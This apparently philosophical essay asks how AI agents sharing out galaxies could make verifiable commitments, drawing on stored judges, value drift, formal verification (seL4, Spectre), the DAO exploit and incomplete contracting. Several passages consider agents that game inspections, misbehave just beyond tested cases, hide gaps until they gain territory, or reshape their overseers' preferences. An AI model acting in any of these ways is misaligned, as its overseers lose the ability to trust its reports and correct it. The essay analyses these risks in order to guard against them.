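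Finnveden and colleagues argue that this is feasible, not that anyone should do it. They consider the argument about storage solid and the argument about drift less certain. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but don't claim to have ruled out every source of drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, since it could tolerate stagnation. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. MacAskill restates and extends the case in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He isn't confident that events with such lasting effects will happen this century, but considers them likely enough to matter a great deal.

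### A judge for the equal-say agent

Suppose the negotiators admit the equal-say agent on condition that it stores a judge, an AI that has spent years discussing equal say with them. When the community with the 300 copies appears, the agent starts 1,000 instances of the judge and describes the disputed vote to each. Nearly all of them might choose the mind rule, whatever order they hear the facts in. The agent would then declare that the proposal has passed. This is better than letting the agent decide for itself, because its own opinion of copies depends on its history.

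The judges' choice might depend on what they hear first, though. Those who first hear that one member multiplied itself to win a vote might choose the lineage rule, while those who first talk to the copies one at a time might choose the mind rule. The scheme then calls for a safe compromise. The obvious one, declaring no result and leaving things as they are, would defeat the proposal, which is the outcome the lineage rule requires. It is hard to find a compromise that doesn't favour one side.

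Finnveden and colleagues warn that constantly resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI minds may matter morally too. If each instance of the judge is a person, the agent creates and ends 1,000 persons every time it holds a hearing. Under the mind rule, those persons might also be entitled to vote, and 1,000 extra votes could decide almost any election in a community of 1,300.

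### Telling drift from learning

The scheme needs a way to distinguish value drift from a proper response to new information. Finnveden and colleagues raise this question themselves. They answer that it depends on the goal, and suggest three signs that an agent's values have drifted:

1. What the agent now wants contradicts the original value, and the original statement was so clear that any sensible listener would recognise the contradiction.
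2. A less informed version of the agent hears a short but faithful summary of what the more informed version wants, and is confident that this breaks a rule it never wanted broken.
3. The agent's verdict depends on something that ought to be irrelevant by its own standards, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

An agent that abolished voting and let the strongest decide would clearly contradict "every person has an equal say". Checking for contradictions doesn't resolve the case of the copies, because both the mind rule and the lineage rule are consistent with that statement.

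A less informed version's answer depends on how someone words the summary. The original equal-say agent will be certain that someone has broken the rule if it hears that one member cast 301 votes, but it will see nothing wrong if it hears that 301 members with a common origin cast one vote each. Those who accept the lineage rule will consider the first summary faithful, and those who accept the mind rule will prefer the second. A longer, more neutral account might avoid the problem, but an agent that has absorbed enough of it to form a considered opinion is no longer the less informed version.

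Under this test, learning can also look like drift. An agent that has met only humans might be appalled to hear that its successor gives votes to minds without bodies. It might be right to object, or it might object only because it had never met such a mind.

Varying the order of the arguments is the most useful test, because it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. If the verdict changes with the order, the judge's value and the facts did not determine it. But a stable verdict may still be wrong. All 1,000 instances start from the same saved mind and share its blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the agreement of 1,000 people who grew up separately. If a new idea changes all the instances in the same way, whatever order they learn it in, the test will not detect the change.

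*Position Paper: Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that a general AI agent's abilities and surroundings will differ so much from ours that it and human beings typically won't share the concepts they would need to agree on values. The paper isn't a reply to the lock-in argument, but the same problem could arise between an AI judge stored today and an AI community a million years from now. Resetting the judge protects it from experiences it doesn't need, but it can't judge the community without learning the community's concepts, and learning them may change the judge's own value. Finnveden and colleagues accept that essential information could cause drift. Their procedures would reduce the resulting arbitrariness, but they don't expect the procedures to remove all of it.

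### Settling an answer or choosing who will give it

The judge's code, J, fixes a verdict J(c, b) for every case c and every briefing b, just as a learning agent's code fixes the function F. The negotiators can ask the judge about copies today, if they think to. For a case nobody has imagined, the code still fixes a verdict for each possible briefing, but people or machines that don't yet exist will write the briefing the judge receives.

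This is still a large gain over F, because the verdict depends on one briefing rather than on everything that has happened to the agent in a million years. But a briefing on an unfamiliar civilisation could run to thousands of pages, so nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of the possible briefings. Finnveden and colleagues also admit that testers can't generate every kind of input in advance, for example because some situations would take too long to simulate. They suggest extra supervision whenever an agent meets something unprecedented, and tools for examining its internal workings.

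Exactly what the agent promised also matters. If it promised that *every person will have an equal say*, the judge can be mistaken about what that requires, and storing the judge perfectly will preserve the mistake. If it promised to do *whatever the judge, properly briefed, decides that equal say requires*, the judge's decision is correct by agreement. The negotiators would have given the judge the authority that Hart thought real judges have when the law doesn't settle a case. Finnveden and colleagues seem to have this in mind when they write that a central source can make "a judgment call that everyone will coordinate around" if it is genuinely unclear how the values apply.

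Storing a judge therefore settles who will decide about the copies, but it settles the decision only if the judge would reach the same one on any fair briefing. The negotiators might be satisfied with that, since a party that fears cruelty can question the judge about it for as long as it likes before signing. But the judge is also a mind, so the negotiators would again be inspecting an agent to predict how it would judge cases they can't describe, although this agent won't change between cases.

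### Values that name a procedure

Parliamentary government is what Benson-Tilsen calls a *process value*, a value about how to make decisions. In *Ah Motiva 2*, he argues that such a value can survive only if it keeps extending itself to whatever is new, even though it seems easy to preserve because its rules can stay the same while everything else changes.

He imagines a parliament that can't understand a new technology powerful enough to shift power away from it. The parliament may deal perfectly with every question it receives, but whoever controls the technology has no reason to bring it questions and will eventually replace the parliament. A new way of thinking would be even more dangerous, because the parliament couldn't regulate it by controlling objects, as it might with nuclear weapons. The parliament could try to ban the new way of thinking, but unless the police understood what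 they were looking for, it could spread in disguise.

The equal-say agent's register could fail in the same way. Suppose the members of a community learn to merge their minds temporarily, settle every question while merged, and then separate and vote unanimously. The register still counts each vote once, but the votes no longer decide anything. For equal say to matter in this community, the agent has to extend it to how decisions are made inside the merged mind, and its original inspectors never discussed what equality would mean there.

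This makes halting inquiry look less safe. Simple systems that keep everyone away from dangerous ideas would have to recognise those ideas in new forms. Finnveden and colleagues' answer is that an institution that dominated the whole world could prevent anyone else from developing new ideas or technologies. The negotiators' agents don't have that power. They hold separate territories and have rival values, so an agent that stopped thinking to protect its value would fall behind neighbours that carried on. It could try to make the neighbours promise never to enter its territory, but its value would then depend on them keeping their promises.

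The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even an institution ruling all of Earth's civilisation would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues accept that aliens are the main exception to their argument. A billion years would be long enough for most people who want their values to last, but perhaps not for agents dividing up galaxies.

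An agent can take a middle course between freezing everything and leaving everything open. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to resist all changes except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The equal-say agent could adopt this plan and let voters decide how its value extends to merged minds and copies. It would then need a rule for who can vote, and it can't choose that rule by a vote without first deciding whether each copy gets a vote.

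## Whether bounded commitments and open-ended values really differ

The agent's promise about spacecraft avoids this circularity because the launch routine can work out how far away a destination is without a vote. Großmann distinguishes such promises from values like equal say by asking what anyone could guarantee. Designers can state a narrow target, for example by restricting an agent to a list of approved actions, and may then be able to meet it. He thinks nobody can give a reliable guarantee for open-ended use. Even if nothing in the world changed and everyone agreed on a target, someone would have to show that the agent meets it in conditions nobody has listed. The target also changes because social norms change, and AI systems may help to change them.

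Großmann considers one serious alternative, a 2024 proposal called *Guaranteed Safe AI*. It combines a model of how the world responds to actions, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee. He replies that the guarantee depends on the specification and the model, and that an accurate model is a lot to assume in an open and changing environment. If he is right, the proposal is a way of making bounded commitments, though perhaps very large ones.

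We can state the distinction using the function F, which assigns an action to every history the agent might have. A bounded commitment specifies a set H of histories and, for each history h in it, a set A(h) of allowed actions. The agent keeps the commitment if

F(h) ∈ A(h) for every h in H

For a bounded commitment, H and A are both exact before anyone opens the code, so the inspectors know what they have to prove, even if the proof is hard. For equal say, which is an open-ended value, H contains every possible history and nobody has defined A for histories that include copies, so the inspectors have no exact statement to prove.

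### Proofs about infinitely many cases

Mathematicians often prove things about infinitely many cases at once, so the number of situations a value applies to can't by itself rule out a proof about it. Suppose a program sorts a list of numbers by setting the last number aside, sorting the rest by the same method, and then inserting the number it set aside just before the first larger one, or at the end if none is larger. The specification requires the same numbers in ascending order.

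A list of one number is already in order. Suppose the program correctly sorts every list of n numbers. Given n + 1 numbers, it sorts n of them correctly and then inserts the remaining one with nothing larger before it and nothing smaller after it, so the whole list is in order and no number is missing. The program therefore works for lists of two, then three, and so on without end. This one-paragraph proof by *induction* covers infinitely many lists.

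The same kind of guarantee is possible for useful software. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. The original version has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed it. The group proved that 7,500 lines of the C code always follow the specification, whatever requests other programs send to the kernel. People wrote the proof and a computer checked it. It has 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each line of code it covers. The whole project, including design, documentation and a good deal of new research, took about 25 person-years.

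This objection is correct, and it shows that the important difference is between fixed and changing terms. Suppose the equal-say agent uses the sorting program to list the members of a community by age, so that the oldest can speak first. One member came into existence 80 years ago and has been paused for 50 of those years. The proof guarantees that the program will put her in the right place for whichever number is in her record, 80 or 30, but it doesn't help anyone decide which number is her age.

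| | One case | Endlessly many cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Would tomorrow's launch cross the limit? | Does the program sort every list? |
| Terms that may change | Will the 300 copies have an equal say tomorrow? | Will every future person have an equal say? |

Inspectors may be able to answer both questions whose terms are fixed, if someone wrote the program with a proof in mind. They may be unable to answer the question about equal say after just one vote.

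The limits on time and range still matter, mostly because they make the terms easier to define. If the agent promised never to send a spacecraft past the limit, with no end date, its launch routine would be slightly easier to verify because it wouldn't have to check the time. But a million years from now, the parties would have to decide what counts as a spacecraft.

### Failures outside the model

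A proof with fixed terms is about a model of the machine, which may leave out things the real machine does. Researchers have proved that seL4 preserves confidentiality, meaning that secrets don't leak from one program to another. But Spectre, a technique made public in 2018, extracts secrets from many modern processors by a route the proof doesn't cover.

Processors save time by predicting what a program will do next and starting that work early. Suppose a program checks whether a request is within bounds before reading from memory. An attacker makes many valid requests, which trains the processor to predict that the check will succeed, and then makes one that is out of bounds. While the check is still running, the processor reads a secret it shouldn't and follows the program's next instruction, which fetches a part of memory that depends on the secret. When the check fails, the processor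 discards the result, but the part it fetched stays in the cache, a small store of recently used data. The attacker can then work out the secret by timing reads from different parts of memory, because the cached part responds fastest.

*Spectre Attacks* (2018) reported the weakness in processors from Intel, AMD and ARM, which are used in billions of devices. It also found that the technique breaks the assumptions behind many software protections, including the separation between processes. According to *Spectre is here to stay* (2019), the leaks come from the methods that make processors fast, so they aren't mere bugs. The Chrome browser's developers found no software remedy that covered every case, so they changed its design to rely on separate processes.

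None of this made seL4's proof false. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that the proof covers only the channels in the hardware model, and that the developers know the model is incomplete. It omits timing, among other things. But someone who had heard only that secrets don't leak would have been wrong to rely on that claim. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) reported on continuing work to verify protection against timing channels. This is difficult because a program changes the state of the hardware merely by using memory, and other programs can detect the change by timing their own work.

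The agent's launch routine has similar weak points. seL4's developers have to assume that no device able to write directly to memory will overwrite the kernel. A device like that in the agent, or a cosmic ray, could change the launch routine without running any of the code the inspectors had verified.

A bounded commitment is therefore only as reliable as its model, but the parties can do more about these failures than about the dispute over copies. seL4's developers can list their assumptions, and a buyer can check each one. When a secret leaks, nobody has to argue about whether it was a secret. The list may still have gaps. For the part of the proof about how the kernel uses memory, the developers admit that their proof checker doesn't force them to include every necessary condition, so readers have to trust that they did.

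### When the code is the whole agreement

Sometimes the parties disagree about whether anything has failed. The best-known case is the DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum, a platform for contracts written as programs that run automatically. *Law and the Blockchain* (Rodrigues, 2019) describes how the DAO raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency, in 2016 from investors who would then vote on which projects to fund.

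The DAO's designers worried that someone with 51% of the votes might vote to send themselves all the money. To protect the minority, they let any investor leave and move their share into a new fund. But the code paid out the share before it reduced the investor's balance. Fortune (2026) compares this to a cash machine that checks your balance, hands over the money and only then deducts it. On 17 June 2016 someone repeatedly requested the same share and moved 3,641,694 ether into a new fund. Rodrigues values the ether at about $50 million and Fortune at about $60 million.

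Most people described the repeated withdrawals of ether from the DAO as theft. But the DAO's published terms said that its "code controls" and that no explanation in any other document could change what the code provided. In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker thanked the DAO for the reward and described the withdrawals as the use of an intentional feature. According to Fortune (2016), the attacker also argued that reversing them would be a seizure of ether "claimed legally through the terms of a smart contract".

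No one, including the founders, had a contractual way to undo the transfer. Between 85% and 89% of ether holders supported a new version of the Ethereum ledger that gave the investors their money back. A minority objected that this destroyed the point of an unalterable contract and kept using the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, in which the transfer still stands. The two groups disagreed about who owned the ether, and their ledgers record different owners.

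One objection is that people argued about what the DAO meant even though it was a short program in fixed terms. But the DAO had no specification separate from its code. Its terms in effect defined the allowed actions, A(h), as whatever the code did, F(h), so the program couldn't break the agreement. The attacker's argument depends on this. Similarly, a determinist who identifies an agent's values with F has to say that the agent never misapplies them.

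A separate specification as simple as "nobody may withdraw more than their balance" would have exposed the flaw before anyone invested. But the specification could have been wrong in some other way, and then the investors would have needed someone to decide whether to follow its wording or its purpose. Rodrigues points out that courts normally do this for contracts. If a contract consists only of code, courts have no opportunity to intervene unless its programmers create one.

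### What counts as a spacecraft

The agent's promise mentions spacecraft, and that word has open texture too. The agent might beam its own code past the limit to a receiver someone else has built there, push an asteroid, or catapult a cloud of dust-sized machines. None of these would use the engines the launch routine controls, so the inspectors' proof would remain correct. The other parties might still feel cheated, because they probably cared more about keeping the agent out of a region than about which vehicle it used.

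When the parties can't decide whether something is a spacecraft, they can err on the side of forbidding it. They might ban the agent from moving any object heavier than a millionth of a gram across the limit, or aiming any transmission past it. This would rule out some harmless things, such as a telescope in the wrong place, but the agent could put up with that for 100 years. Equal say has no such remedy, because neither answer is safe when they can't decide who is a person. If the agent gives every copy a vote, it dilutes everyone else's votes, and if it refuses, it may deny 300 people a vote.

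Erring on one side doesn't remove every doubt. The agent can't stop giving off heat, so the parties can't ban all heat without banning the agent. But the agent could vary the heat to send a message, much as the Spectre attack uses the time a computer takes to respond, so the parties would have to decide what counts as a transmission.

Today's language models have the same problem on a small scale. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) defines a guarantee for a model that is supposed to keep to one subject. Let O be the set of all off-topic responses. The model meets the guarantee at level ε if

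P(y | x) ≤ ε for every response y in O and every prompt x

This is a strong commitment because it holds however cleverly the prompt is written. But nobody can establish it for the whole of O, so the researchers use a finite collection of off-topic responses to represent it. The result is exact for that collection, but how useful it is for other responses depends on how well the collection represents off-topic responses in general. The limit also applies to each response separately. If ε is one in a trillion, a trillion off-topic responses could still have a total probability of 1.

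Terms can therefore be more or less fixed. A definition based on mass and distance will probably face few unforeseen cases in 100 years, and if one arises, the parties can choose a better definition for the next period. The 300 copies are already an unforeseen case for the word "person".

### A thousand terms of a hundred years

If the parties can renew a promise every 100 years, they might hope that enough renewals will add up to a guarantee without limit. Suppose each term has a 0.1% chance of failing in a way that nobody can put right, independently of the others. The chance that the arrangement survives 1,000 terms is

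(1 − 0.001)<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.37

A process with a 99.9% chance of working in each 100-year term has about a 37% chance of lasting 100,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a million years. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 95,000 per term.

The failure rate might not stay the same. If the parties learned enough from each inspection to halve it every time, the risks would add up to only 0.2%, and the arrangement would have about a 99.8% chance of lasting forever. Failures might also share a cause. If the only risk is a flaw in the inspectors' tools that is either present from the start or not, an arrangement that survives its early terms will probably survive the rest. Großmann gives reasons to expect the failure rate to rise instead. One failure can spread if the agent copies itself, and competition may favour agents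 that become more effective but behave worse.

Gumbau Mezquita claims a more general result about repeated inspection by inspectors who have a limited number of tests, limited time, or a limited vocabulary for describing what they observe. If their scheme never rejects correct evidence, he says, then some changing agent will pass at every stage while violating the requirement throughout. For example, if the inspectors test a million cases in the first term and two million in the second, an agent could misbehave in each term just beyond the last case they test.

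This shows that such an agent could exist, but not that the agent being inspected is one. Inspectors can also protect themselves by rejecting any agent they can't prove safe, though they would then turn away some honest agents. If their proofs are sound and the specification doesn't change, they will never certify an agent that violates it.

In that case, though, the parties hardly need the renewals, because one proof by induction about the launch routine could cover all 1,000 terms. The main reason to renew is that the hardware, the agent's rivals and the meaning of "spacecraft" may all have changed. Each renewal then includes a new judgement about what to promise, which no proof from the first term can supply.

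Renewal also depends heavily on people or machines that don't exist yet. The later enforcers will need access to the agent's current code, the skill to understand it, and enough power to stop the agent if it fails. They will have to know what the original promise was for to translate it. And they must still want to enforce it, even if the agent has offered them something better. The first negotiators can't verify any of this by reading the agent's code.

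The agent may even influence what its enforcers want. Großmann calls it *performative target shift* when an AI system's actions change the preferences that people will later use to judge it. After living beside the equal-say agent for 900 years, a community might approve of how it treats copies mainly because the agent taught them to think about copies that way. Their inspection would be real and their approval sincere, but both might have horrified the first negotiators.

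### A test that nobody could pass

Suppose the negotiators require every party to show that its values will never lead, in any situation or under any theory, to something the others abhor. The equal-say agent can't show this, and neither can any human. The test would exclude everyone, so it can't separate acceptable parties from unacceptable ones.

This objection is decisive against the test but not against the distinction, which can still help the parties decide what to put in their agreement. People face a similar choice whenever they write a contract. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares designing an AI system's rewards to writing contracts. Economists call a contract *complete* if it specifies what follows from every action in every state of the world. For decades, economists and legal scholars have thought that such contracts are usually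 impossible.

A contract that looks complete may still have gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. As written, the seller must deliver even if a hurricane destroys the crop, and the buyer must pay even if the peas are rotten, although both parties would probably have wanted exceptions for these cases. Some gaps exist because nobody thought of the case, because writing it down would cost too much, or because no court could check what happened. Parties also leave gaps on purpose, sometimes because they plan to renegotiate when they know more, or because they expect a third party with better information to fill the gap.

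Contracts work anyway because they have a lot of outside support. Imagine a robot that receives a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot will knock it over, because its reward doesn't depend on vases. A person with the same contract will walk around the vase, because she knows that the law, her reputation and ordinary decency add unwritten terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that any robust solution to AI alignment will need such outside support too.

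They don't think designers could build a community's norms into the machine, because that would be as hard as writing a complete contract. The boxes might contain medical equipment for injured people, in which case nobody would care if the vase broke, unless those people held it sacred and believed that breaking it would prevent their recovery.

Parties who divide up galaxies may have much less outside support than this. A human employer and a worker share a language, a legal system and many ideas about what is reasonable. An agent that values equal say and one that values only the amount of energy it controls may share none of these, so they can't rely on the same unwritten terms and will have to write more terms down or agree on who will supply them.

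### Terms that rivals could accept

The parties can start with limited promises about the things they fear most. Each promise can depend on what the others do, as FairBot's cooperation does, and can cover a stated period. The parties should also consider what several agents can do together. Großmann argues that alignment doesn't carry over from individuals to groups, and promises may not either. For example, one agent could carry a cargo up to its own limit and hand it to another whose limit is further out, and neither would have broken its promise.

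An agent rewarded only for promises that inspectors can measure may neglect what they can't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe research on people who do several tasks, only some of which are easy to measure. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. If the equal-say agent gains territory every time it passes an inspection of its launches, it may put its effort into passing and neglect how its communities are governed. Smaller rewards for what is easy to check may produce better results overall.

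Handing out resources in stages would let the parties learn about one another before they commit everything. The agent might receive one star system, then a hundred after a second inspection, and a galaxy only much later. This wouldn't expose an agent that would stop giving everyone an equal say once it controlled more than half of the resources in its region. The parties could therefore cap every share well below half, so that the others could still act together against anyone who changed.

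They also have to decide in advance what happens if a renewal fails. In an ordinary renegotiation, a party that is content with the old contract can demand payment for accepting a new one. Economists call this *hold-up*, and the original contract determines each side's bargaining power. If the agent keeps all its territory when talks break down, it can refuse every new inspection, but it has a reason to agree if part of that territory would go back to the others and they are able to take it.

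A party may also keep quiet about a gap that it expects to benefit from. Suppose the equal-say agent already knows how to make copies of minds and sees that its value doesn't settle how to count them. It might say nothing until it holds its share. Negotiators with access to the agent's code may be able to learn from its stored memory what it foresaw when it signed, which people can rarely do with each other. The agreement could say that any gap a party concealed will be interpreted against that party.

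The parties need a procedure for cases that nobody foresaw, and they can specify much of it in fixed terms. They might agree that the original signatories, listed by name and with one vote each, will decide all disputes about who counts as a person. Or they might give the decision to a stored judge. A fixed list settles who can vote without first having to settle who counts as a person. But the list is arbitrary, and it would give the copies no say in the decision that matters most to them.

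Großmann makes a similar point about proposals to align AI with whatever a fair process produces. He finds them more plausible than a single correct set of values, but thinks they move the problem to defining a fair process. Even that would be progress for the negotiators, because they can question one another about a procedure before they sign, but not about cases nobody has thought of.

The parties might try to learn about an agent's values from how often it uses the procedure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that willingness to ask for guidance could be a sign of good values, since an agent that disagrees with its overseers loses more when they overrule it. They also note that an agent could exploit this by asking often about matters on which it already agrees with them and never about the rest.

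### Admitting an abhorrent value or excluding an acceptable one

The negotiators must still decide whom to admit, and they can be wrong in either direction. Let p be the probability that a party's values will turn out to be abhorrent to the others. Let G be what the others gain by admitting the party if its values are acceptable, and L what they lose if its values are abhorrent, both compared with excluding it. Admission is worthwhile on average if

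(1 − p)G > pL, or equivalently p < G / (G + L)

If the possible loss from admitting the party is 99 times the possible gain, the others should admit it only if p, the probability of the loss, is below 1%. If they can verify limited promises that reduce the loss to nine times the gain, they can accept any p below 10%. They may know no more than before about how the party's values will develop, but they don't need to be as certain.

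An agent limited to a small territory can still cause a large loss. If it extorts resources from others by threatening to mistreat animals or people, it needs only enough territory to hold its victims. A promise not to create such victims would therefore be worth more than a limit on territory, if the parties could state it exactly. To do so, they would have to say which beings can suffer, and it would be sensible to protect any that might.

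A mistaken exclusion can also do damage. The excluded party loses its part of the future even though its values would have harmed nobody, and the others lose what they would have gained from dealing with it. The excluded party may also fight, since it has nothing left to gain by keeping the peace. Negotiators are likely to make this mistake often if they judge other minds by how familiar those minds seem.

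The parties can usually correct the mistake of wrongly excluding an agent more easily than that of wrongly admitting one. They can't easily take back a galaxy from an agent that has settled it, but they could hold some galaxies in reserve and offer one to an excluded party after further inspections. That party would have a reason to wait instead of fighting. But it would have to trust the others to keep the reserve intact, so it might reasonably ask to inspect their code.
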